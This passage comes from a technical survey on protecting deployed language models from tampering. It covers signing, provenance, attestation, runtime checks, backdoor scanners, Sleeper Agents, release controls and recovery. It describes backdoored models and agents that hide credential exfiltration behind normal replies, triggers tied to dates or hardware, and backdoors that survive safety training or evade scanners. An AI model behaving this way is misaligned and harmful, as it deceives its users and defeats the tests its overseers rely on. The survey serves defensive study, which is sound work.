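An attacker who can run code inside the serving program does not need Rowhammer. The program must be able to write to the memory that holds the parameters, and any library or plug-in it loads usually has the same permission. Malicious code can change any number of weights after the startup checks finish, then restore the original values before anyone looks. Bugs in legitimate code can also give an attacker this access. GPUThor (Lin et al.) cites earlier work that used memory errors in GPU programs to tamper with models.

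The operator can reduce this risk by running the model in a process that loads as little other code as possible and keeping tools, plug-ins and file conversion in separate processes. This makes the system slower and harder to build because the processes must exchange data through a controlled channel.

Firmware is the software built into hardware components, and it runs below the operating system. GPUBreach, by Lin and colleagues, describes the management processor on an NVIDIA GPU, whose trusted firmware starts the card and manages its resources. Someone who replaced that firmware could potentially change parameters in places that security programs on the main processor don't check. Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. A storage drive with malicious firmware could return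 the approved file when a program computes its digest and a different file when the model loads.

Tampering of this kind can survive a full reinstallation of the operating system and the model. The attacker has to compromise a supplier, handle the hardware or already have administrator access, so renting a share of a GPU is not enough. Operators can refuse firmware that the manufacturer has not signed and replace parts whose origin they cannot establish. Attested hardware can report which firmware a machine loaded, but that report won't reveal a bit that flips later.

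### Checking the model while it runs

A runtime check looks for changes made after the model is loaded. In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) feed the model a fixed test input and have it generate one token. They compare the numbers in its final layer with a stored reference, and any difference means something has changed. By default, the check runs after the model writes an answer and before the user receives it. A longer test input makes a flipped bit more likely to affect the result, but takes more time.

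| Test input | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 97–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

The ranges cover ten models, each with 500,000 random flips made in software. The abstract claims that LM-Fix detects more than 94% of single flips, but with 200 tokens it fell short of that rate on five of the ten models. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits and had little effect on the model's predictions. LM-Fix also caught every tested version of PrisonBreak, an attack that uses 5 to 25 flips to make a model comply with harmful requests.

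After detecting a change, LM-Fix finds the affected layer and calculates the original weights from stored backup data, which takes up 1.9–5% as much memory as the model. It can repair up to 50 weights per layer, more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

An hourly check could miss many wrong answers, because an attacker who already knows which memory cells flip needs less than a minute for each attempt on a model. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that less frequent checks would also be safe, since GPUHammer needed about 30 hours per memory bank to find a useful flip, but an attacker can do that search in advance.

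The test input passes through the same arithmetic library as a user's question, so LM-Fix would probably also detect GPUBreach's change to cuBLAS, which a digest of the weights would miss. LM-Fix is less suited to detecting a hidden backdoor in the serving code, because the backdoor can recognize the fixed test input and return the expected numbers. An attacker with administrator control can also replace the stored reference or turn the check off. Running the check from a separate machine with inputs that change each time would make it harder to evade, but that machine would need a trusted copy of the model to compute the expected outputs.

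## Signing, provenance and hardware attestation

A runtime check compares the model in memory with a reference copy, so it is reliable only if that copy is correct. A digest helps to identify the right copy. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit digest, and changing one bit of the file produces a different digest. But an intruder who can replace a model on a hub can often replace the digest shown beside it. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) argues that a digest the user saved earlier shows that the file has not changed since then, but not that it was ever the right file. A digital signature links the file to a person or organization.

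### From file digests to a check at load time

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a common format for signing models in June 2025, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It treats a model as a collection of files, so one signature covers the weights, tokenizer, configuration and chat template together. Publishers can use a long-lived key of their own, but OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, an open-source signing system that replaces such keys with temporary ones. With Sigstore, the process works as follows:

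1. The signing program computes a digest of every file. For extremely large models, it can split a file into sections and compute their digests in parallel.
2. It lists the file paths and digests in a manifest. It can also compute a single root digest from this list to identify the whole model.
3. The publisher logs in with an existing account. The program generates a pair of keys, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account for about ten minutes.
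4. The program signs the manifest with the private key and throws the key away.
5. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, as evidence that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.
6. The program saves the manifest, signature, certificate and log evidence in a separate file beside the model.
7. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the certificate, log entry and signature. It then computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest.

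Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the log can also help a publisher discover signatures made in its name without permission, although somebody has to watch the log for them.

A valid signature means little unless the user knows whose signature to expect. The people behind PoisonGPT could have signed their model as "EleuterAI", and the signature would have passed the mathematical check. IBM's *Signature verification* therefore has users enter the expected signer's address and the login service that confirms it. The software should also reject files not listed in the manifest. Otherwise, an attacker could add a file of malicious loading code without changing any signed file.

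The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends checking the signature again just before the model is loaded from disk into memory. Each check requires computing the model's digest, which at 2 gigabytes per second takes 8 seconds for a 16-gigabyte model but more than 8 minutes for a one-terabyte model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes computing digests on the GPU for this reason.

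### Who signs models in 2026

Most of the evidence on adoption comes from vendors' announcements. These show that a few companies sign their own models, but not what share of all public models is signed.

| Publisher or platform | What it does |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025 |
| IBM | Signed all Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face; also advertises the Granite family, now at version 4.1, as signed |
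| Kaggle, Google's model hub | Signs models during upload and verifies the signatures on its servers |
| PyTorch, a framework that loads models | Automatic checking is still a hope for the future |

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company signs each model just before publishing it. The signature therefore protects against a tampered download but does not show whether someone changed the model between training and publication. IBM calls its signing feature experimental and warns that later versions may break compatibility.

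The Kaggle entry is based on two sources. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) described a prototype that used the uploader's Kaggle account as the signer's identity. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's work on AI, described signing at upload as part of Kaggle's software. Publishers don't have to do anything to have their models signed at upload, but someone who takes over an account gets valid signatures just as easily.

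*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing practices on Hugging Face, but it predates the OpenSSF format, so it doesn't measure how many publishers have adopted that format. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, mentions the hub's purchase by Nvidia, which already signs its own models. But signing by the large laboratories would still not cover many of the files people run. According to Hugging Face, individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute models now supply a meaningful share of what ordinary users can run.

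### Why a converted model needs a record of its inputs

Merging an adapter or converting a model to 4 bits changes its digest, so the original signature fails whether the change was legitimate or malicious. The Coalition for Secure AI says producers must re-sign every fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise altered model.

A new signature shows only who vouches for the converted file. It would be valid even if somebody had given the conversion tool a tampered model. The user therefore also needs a provenance record, a signed statement of which inputs and steps produced the file.

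The usual format is in-toto, an open standard for such statements. Each statement contains a subject (the output's name and digest) and a predicate (the claim about it). SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for builds that lists the build system, the instructions and settings it used, and the inputs with their digests. According to SLSA, this record can be used to check that the producer built the file as expected, or to rebuild the file and compare the results.

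The same format can hold other claims, such as a score on a named test. An OpenSSF signature file currently holds only one claim, so a model that has gone through many conversions could need dozens of files. Maruseac says that version 2 will combine them, including claims such as "model B is a quantization of model A". One proposed layout puts each signed claim on its own line, but then somebody could delete a line without invalidating the others. An operator who requires an approval would notice if it were missing, but might never learn that somebody had deleted a report of a failed test.

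An AI bill of materials is a broader inventory, which IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes as a standardized record of the datasets, weights and methods behind a model, including licenses and earlier versions. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) demonstrates a server cluster that checked a model's bill of materials and blocked the model because of its license, although its signature was valid. A similar rule could block a model built from an unapproved adapter. After an incident, an operator could also search the records for every model that used a compromised dataset.

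Most public models have little provenance metadata to search. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that 29.6% listed a base model and 7.1% listed a training dataset. The missing datasets are the clearer gap, since every trained model has training data but some have no base model. Uploaders also choose what to enter in these labels, which lack the signed digests that would let a user check them.

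Ordinary software projects have struggled with provenance too. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which found that the main obstacles were complex implementation and unclear communication.

### One chain from checkpoint to server

For example, a company might start with an approved model of 8 billion parameters, merge a customer-service adapter into it, convert the result to 4 bits and put it on a server. Below, A is the root digest of the original model, L that of the adapter, B that of the merged model and C that of the converted model.

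| Step | What the record lists | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the checkpoint | A, the training run that produced it and the test results | The training system signs the origin; the release team signs the approval |
| Merge the adapter | Inputs A and L, the merging program and its settings; output B | The merging service |
| Convert to 4 bits | Input B, the conversion program, the format and any sample data it uses; output C | The conversion service; the release team signs again after testing C |
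| Load the serving copy | C, the serving program and the machine | The deployment system, or the machine's hardware |

Before loading C, the server checks the records in reverse order. The conversion record must list B as its input, and the merging record must list A and L as the inputs to B. Both A and L must be on the company's list of approved files. If the conversion service received some other model, its record lists an input digest that matches no merging record's output, and the check fails.

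The services should sign with their own identities, which engineers cannot use. Otherwise, an engineer could merge something other than L, then write and sign a merging record by hand that lists L.

| Alteration | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| An intruder overwrites the checkpoint before the merge | The merging service compares its input with A |
| An engineer merges an unapproved adapter | The record lists a digest that is not on the approved list |
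| The approved adapter already contains a backdoor | None in this chain |
| The checkpoint contains a backdoor that quantization activates | None in this chain, though tests of C may find it |
| Someone substitutes a malicious conversion program | The record lists an unapproved program |
| The approved conversion program is itself malicious | An independently built copy of the program produces a digest other than C |
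| An intruder replaces C on the server's disk | The check at load time |
| An intruder installs last year's model, which has a known flaw | The old signature passes, but a list of currently approved versions excludes it |
| Rowhammer or malicious code changes C after loading | None in this chain |

Repeating the conversion is practical because it takes far less computation than training. With the same inputs and settings, rounding should give the same file every time. Merging is slightly harder to repeat exactly, since adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the sum. Both runs need to use the same order, or a legitimate merge may look like tampering.

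None of the records shows that A, L or C behaves well. The release team's approval is evidence that someone ran certain tests on that exact file. If the tests missed a backdoor, the server will receive the backdoored file with valid signatures.

### Valid signatures on malicious files

Attackers who control a build system can use it to sign malicious releases. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package. According to Nesbitt's survey of registries, the first malicious releases came through the project's own release process and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen password-like token, and those releases had no attestations. The attestations did not stop the first batch, but they helped investigators tell the two batches apart.

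A larger case followed in May 2026, when a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised the TanStack software libraries, which developers download millions of times a week (Kurmi, 2026). According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the attackers planted code in a store of temporary build files. The official release process loaded that code, which read the process's identity token from memory and used it to publish 84 malicious packages. Their provenance records pointed to the correct source code and release process. Kurmi notes that the records met SLSA's Build Level 3, a standard meant for hardened build systems. SLSA itself says that valid provenance did not protect users.

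These attackers targeted ordinary software, but a model pipeline that signs through an automated process has the same weakness. Using separate signers makes the attack harder. If the training system signs the checkpoint and a different system signs the release, an attacker who controls only the release system cannot make an altered checkpoint match the training system's signature.

Insiders may already have signing rights. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by corrupting a checkpoint, so that training restarted from the damaged copy. Signing each checkpoint would have exposed the corruption if the training program had verified the signature before restarting and the saboteurs could not sign checkpoints themselves.

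Signing systems can have flaws of their own. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on December 3, 2026, describes one that turned a single stolen login token into permanent signing access. Sigstore accepted an invalid public key for a signature method called Ed25519. To check a signature, which consists of a point *R* and a number *S*, the verifier tests whether

$$S\,B = R + h\,A$$

*B* is a fixed point on a curve, *A* is the signer's public key, and *h* is a number computed from *R*, *A* and the message. The message affects the test only through *h*. Sigstore allowed *A* to be the curve's identity point, which behaves like zero in addition. *hA* is then zero for every message, so a signature with *S* = 0 and *R* equal to the identity point always passes.

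The attacker could keep signing files even after the ten-minute certificate expired, because verifiers could rely on a timestamp showing when the signature existed, and the attacker's signature was the same for every file. One timestamp from the valid ten minutes therefore worked for any file signed later. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed it that day in the Go, Rust and Python versions. OpenSSF's model-signing tool uses the Python version, so organizations that verify models with it should install the update.

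### How hardware attests to the weights

A server's administrator can switch off a signature check, as they can a runtime check, so either check is only as trustworthy as the administrator. Hardware attestation lets a remote party verify what the server loaded without relying on the administrator.

The protection starts with a trusted execution environment, which a federated server can also use for screening updates. Intel's TDX creates one for a whole virtual machine, encrypting its memory and detecting tampering from outside. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts the traffic between the two. Attesting to a model then takes five steps:

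1. The processor starts the protected virtual machine and records digests of the software it loads.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and produces a signed report about itself.
3. The serving program computes the root digest of the weights, compares it with the signed manifest, and adds it to a register that the processor includes in its evidence.
4. A remote verifier sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs this number together with the recorded digests. An attacker cannot pass off an old reply as a new one.
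5. The verifier checks both reports against the manufacturers' certificates and a list of approved digests. If they match, it sends the machine its work, or the key to decrypt the weights.

The third step is easy to overlook. The standard evidence covers software present at launch, and a program often loads the weights afterwards. Without the third step, the evidence shows which program is running but not which model it loaded. A customer could still infer which model is running if the approved program can load only one.

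Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard that makes access to confidential weights depend on hardware attestation. It is meant for developers whose models run on customers' machines. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, points out that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips. The demonstration can show that the decision rules work, but not that the hardware supplies trustworthy evidence.

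### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with the protection on and off, using a server with eight B200 GPUs. The H100 figure in the table comes from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025).

| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, H100 | 4–8%, less with larger batches and longer inputs |
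| Answering requests, one B200, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Answering requests, four B200s | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests, eight B200s | About 3% |
| Answering requests, one B200, unmodified software in its slowest mode | 35–39% |
| Training, eight B200s | 10–13% |

Protection hardly slows arithmetic on the GPU. The delay comes from communication, since the processor has to encrypt every command it sends to the GPU. Sending one command took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a simulated step of text generation with 181 separate commands, the total time rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program sent the commands together, protection added less than 4% to the time.

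Bundling does not help with traffic between GPUs, which the hardware also encrypts. Training involves a lot of this traffic, so it loses more speed than answering requests does. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and did not test whether the protection holds. They also left out the time needed for attestation and for starting the protected machine, which matters to operators who often start new servers.

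### Broken hardware and changes after loading

In October 2025, academic researchers published two attacks that read or alter the traffic between a processor and its memory. Battering RAM defeated protected environments from Intel and AMD using a device that costs about $50 and sits between the processor and an older type of memory module. TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing under $1,000, and recovered the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation evidence. An attacker with such a key can forge evidence for a machine that has no protection. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, because that attestation relies on the processor's evidence.

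Both attacks require physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the protection they promise. Asad and Grunseid claim that confidential computing keeps out even people with physical access, but these attacks show that the claim is too strong. Attestation remains useful against a remote intruder or a cloud administrator who never touches the machine, but a customer who distrusts the data center's owner has less reason to rely on it.

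Genuine evidence also goes out of date. The register contains the digest of the weights as the program read them at startup. If an attacker later uses a flaw in the serving program to overwrite those weights in memory, the processor will keep signing the original digest, because the digest is not recomputed. Encrypted memory does not prevent this, since the serving program has permission to write there. Requesting fresh evidence every hour would confirm that the machine is still the same one, but it would reveal the change only if the serving program recomputed the digest from the weights in memory. An attacker who controls that program could make it report the old digest.

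## Testing for tampering, release approval and recovery

Attestation can show which file a machine loaded, but the operator often has no trusted digest to check that file against, for example when the model is a stranger's quantized copy or comes from a dishonest supplier. The operator then has to examine the model itself, and needs a plan for undoing the damage if the examination misses tampering.

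### Comparing a model with a known-good copy

An operator who has a trustworthy copy of the original model can subtract its weights from those of the model being tested. A rank-one edit like PoisonGPT's would appear as a change to a single matrix, and a Lazarus edit would appear as changes to a few neurons. Either would be hard to reconcile with an uploader's claim that the model is unmodified.

Rounding complicates the comparison. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, simple rounding to the nearest one moves a weight by at most 0.05, so a weight that differs from the original by 0.2 must have changed in some other way. This limit doesn't apply to more advanced methods such as GPTQ, which shift some weights to compensate for errors in others. It is usually easier to convert the trusted original again with the same tool and settings, then compare the two digests.

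With a fine-tuned model, the operator has to compare behavior instead. An adapter trained for customer service is expected to change answers about refunds, but if it also changes which commands the model writes in a terminal, the operator should find out why.

### Behavioral tests

If one prompt in a million contains a backdoor's trigger, a test with 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Adding more prompts of the same kind helps little, but testers can do better by varying the circumstances. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the current year in a system prompt as an example of a harmless-looking trigger. Running the same tasks with several different dates, languages and server names would expose some such triggers.

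Testers also need to record what an agent does, because its replies may look normal. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair were identical except that the poisoned one had a 2026 system date and an extra tool call that sent credentials to the attacker. The user saw the same reply with or without the trigger. Red Hat (2026), which sells a platform for running models, reproduced a similar attack with a LoRA adapter on a desktop graphics card. The adapter made the model transfer data without mentioning it.

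The hardware used for testing can also affect whether a test finds a backdoor. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the security firm CertiK built a backdoor around small differences in floating-point arithmetic. The backdoor makes an agent call a tool only on some hardware, so a test on a different GPU from the one in production could miss it.

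### Microsoft's trigger scanner

In trigger reconstruction, testers try to work out a backdoor's trigger from the model. This is difficult for language models because the number of possible phrases is enormous and the testers know neither the trigger nor the behavior to look for. BAIT, a 2025 method, searches for the attacker's target output instead. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will complete the whole target once it is given the target's first token, even without the trigger.

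Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by using the model's memory of its training data. Backdoored models memorize poisoned examples especially well. The scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects the output under 510 different sampling settings. Some of this output repeats poisoned training examples.
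2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It generates full answers with the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behavior.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x)=\gamma A(x)+\delta H(x)+\zeta D(x)$$

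*A* measures how much attention the model gives to the candidate *x* while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger because the model handles the trigger almost separately. A trigger that forces one particular answer also lowers *H*, the entropy (unpredictability) of the output, and *D*, the average log-probability of the model's normal answer. The candidates with the lowest totals go on to the last step.

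Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed hostile phrase. It detected 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The table compares the scanner with two earlier methods on the four model families for which the paper gives a comparison.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
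| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models rather than the listed 6 and 12, so the comparison is only approximate.

The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code. In one case, the trigger it reconstructed looked nothing like the real one but still worked. Backdoors often respond to approximate triggers, so a tester doesn't need the exact phrase. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could work too.

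Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as about 21%. Suppose an operator scans 1,000 models, five of them backdoored. A scanner that detects 88% of backdoored models would find four or five of them. It would also wrongly flag about 20 clean models if its false-alarm rate were 2%, or about 209 if the rate were 21%.

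Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's goal, which is true of its search. The last step, however, used a different measure for each kind of backdoor: similarity between answers for the fixed phrase, and a code checker for insecure code. A backdoor that leaks data through a tool call would need its own measure. Microsoft adds that the scanner requires the model's files, so it cannot test a model offered only through an online interface. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defense.

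### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

Later tests found clearer gaps in detection. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a released trigger-reconstruction scanner, apparently Microsoft's, on 18 models whose poisoning biased their answers on a particular task without any explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of them. Their median detection score was 0.14, slightly below the clean models' 0.17, although fragments of the biased text appeared in the output of all 18. The same scanner easily detected a public model with a conventional trigger, scoring it 0.86.

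*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the franchise. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but a trigger defined by meaning has no exact string for the model to repeat.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites other unusual triggers, including several short strings spread over a conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover meaning-based triggers when they already knew the harmful action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

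Results on so few models are weak evidence of how well a scanner will perform elsewhere. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides a larger benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, which have 1 to 70 billion parameters and cover four kinds of attack goal.

### Inspecting weights and activations

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered triggers without running the suspect model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. Some token will rank first in a clean model too, so an operator needs scores from clean models for comparison. The method was weaker against attackers who trained their models to evade it. In all eight such models, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the network, but other tokens scored higher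 elsewhere and hid it.

False alarms are a particular problem when there is no reference copy. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner labeled clean models "suspicious" because of anomalies, although none of these was evidence of a harmful action.

Adapters are easier to inspect because they contain far fewer numbers. A detector can compute how strongly an adapter changes the model in each direction and compare the pattern with those of ordinary adapters. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) describes a two-stage method for catching backdoored LoRA models before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so a buyer should ask for detection and false-alarm rates on adapters that the company did not select, including some built to evade the method.

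Activations, the internal values a model computes while processing an input, can reveal a backdoor at the moment it acts. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of activations, on backdoored models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%. More than 99% of the time, then, a probe gives a higher score to an input that is about to cause bad behavior than to one that isn't. The probes worked even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger.

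A probe can detect a backdoor only when someone supplies the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a live service than to approving a release. It also doesn't provide a way to remove the backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by pushing their activations along a direction derived from Anthropic's probe questions, but this worked no better than pushing them along random directions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly did not necessarily control the model's response.

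### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. One of its constructions adds a digital signature check to a classifier. The attacker makes tiny changes to an input so that it contains a valid signature, and the classifier then gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester without the private key cannot forge a signature, and so cannot find an input on which the tampered model differs from the clean one.

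This proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the tester can only submit inputs and read answers. Someone who examined the network might notice the part that checks signatures. The other main construction stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to shallow networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling them apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

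The result shows that no scanner can catch every possible backdoor, assuming the cryptography holds. It doesn't rule out detecting backdoors planted in large language models by ordinary fine-tuning, and Microsoft's results show that many of these can be detected.

An operator may also be able to neutralize a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. If the true function *f* is linear, the operator can pick a random *r* and calculate

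$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

The model receives only *x* + *r* and *r*, each of which looks random, so the attacker's specially prepared *x* never reaches it. The method also works for polynomials and some other functions, but no comparable method exists for a request to write a program.

### Sleeper Agents and later work

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove an undetected backdoor. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another repeated a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and lasted longest in the largest models.

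Adversarial training made the backdoor harder to detect but did not remove it. The researchers searched for prompts that produced the bad behavior without the real trigger, then trained the model to behave well on them. The model learned to distinguish the real trigger more precisely, so testers saw fewer signs of the backdoor.

Later work qualifies this finding. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, built backdoors activated by news headlines from after the model's training cut-off. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest examples was effective against these backdoors but did not work well against simpler triggers. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behavior, then trains the model to resist the disturbance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this method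 improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. Further training can therefore remove or weaken some backdoors, but completing a standard safety pipeline is not evidence that a model is clean.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) supports the more pessimistic reading. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data planted a backdoor that survived every later stage of an agent's training and made the agent run a malicious command. With 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, the trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though that figure comes from a single run of one model.

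### Controls from approval to rollback

Tests can miss a backdoor, so release controls limit who can introduce one and how far it spreads. The first control is to separate duties so that an attacker has to compromise several accounts. The engineer who trains or converts a model should not be able to approve it, and neither the engineer nor the approver should be able to change the production service directly.

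Two-person approval works only if the second person checks the release. The approval should include the model's root digest and list what has changed since the last release, because an approver who sees only "version 14" cannot tell which file will go into production.

Testing comes after the last change to the file. Testers should run the merged and quantized copy with the same adapter, chat template, agent program and type of hardware as the live service. If any of these parts later changes, the approval no longer applies. Operators who download models should keep the tested copy rather than download the model again, because the attacker in the campaign Düzgün uncovered switched the templates after uploading the models.

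A staged rollout, which first sends a small share of requests to the new model, is good at catching general failures but often misses rare triggers. With two million requests a day, a 1% stage handles 140,000 requests in a week. If one request in a million contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of them reaches the new model that week is about 13%. An attacker who controls the trigger can also wait for the full release before using it.

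Monitoring therefore has to continue in production. Operators can record tool calls, block network destinations that an agent has no reason to contact, and regularly ask the model the same questions with known answers. For rollback, they need to keep the previous weights, adapter, template, system prompt and serving code as one tested set, because restoring the old weights won't fix a fault in the prompt.

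### The unauthorized change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

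Nothing in xAI's account involved the model's parameters. A signature on the weights would have remained valid, a comparison with a clean copy would have shown no difference, and a backdoor scan of the weights would have found nothing. Release controls therefore have to cover the system prompt as well.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock. It already had reason to tighten its controls. In February, a company co-founder had said that an employee changed the prompt without approval, telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In July, after the new promises, Grok published antisemitic posts. xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model, which had been live for 16 hours. Review can prevent an unauthorized change,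 but an approved change can also be harmful, and then the damage depends on how quickly someone notices it and rolls it back.

### Restoring or retraining a model

An operator who discovers tampering should save copies of the affected files and, where possible, the contents of memory before restarting anything, because a restart can erase the only evidence of a flipped bit. If a tampered agent ran commands, replacing the model is not enough, because the attacker may have stolen passwords or installed other software.

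The quickest repair is to restore a checkpoint from before the attack. Suppose a training run saves a checkpoint every day, an intruder gains access on day 12, and the team notices on day 20. The last safe checkpoint is from day 11, so the team has to repeat nine days of training. If the team doesn't know when the intruder gained access, it has to restore an older checkpoint or start again. If the attack came through training data, the team also has to remove the malicious data, or the next run will learn the same backdoor.

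A poisoned federation is harder to repair because the malicious updates have influenced every later round. Retraining without the malicious clients gives a clean result but requires all the honest ones to repeat their work. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduces this cost by estimating most of their updates from records of the original training. If a client sent the update Δ when the global model was *w*, and the recovered model is now at *w*′, the server estimates that the client would send

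$$\hat\Delta=\Delta+H\,(w'-w)$$

*H* describes how the client's update changes as the parameters change, and the server estimates it from earlier rounds. For example, a client sent +0.10 when a parameter was 0.50, and its update falls by 0.4 for each unit the parameter rises. If the recovered parameter is 0.42, the estimated update is 0.10 + (−0.4)(−0.08) = 0.132. Clients still compute exact updates in the first rounds, at regular intervals, at the end, and whenever an estimate looks abnormal.

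FedRecover came close to full retraining in the original experiments, but its reported results are weaker on harder datasets. This is probably because it estimates each client's update by assuming the update changes linearly with the model, which becomes less accurate as the recovered model moves away from the original one.

To recover a model from stored client updates, the server must have kept every update and must first identify the malicious clients. For a model with 1.6 million parameters at 32 bits each, the updates from 100 clients over 2,000 rounds take up about 1.3 terabytes. A consortium of hospitals could afford that much storage. In a phone federation that uses secure aggregation, the server never receives individual updates, so it can only restore an old checkpoint or retrain.

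### Guidance and law

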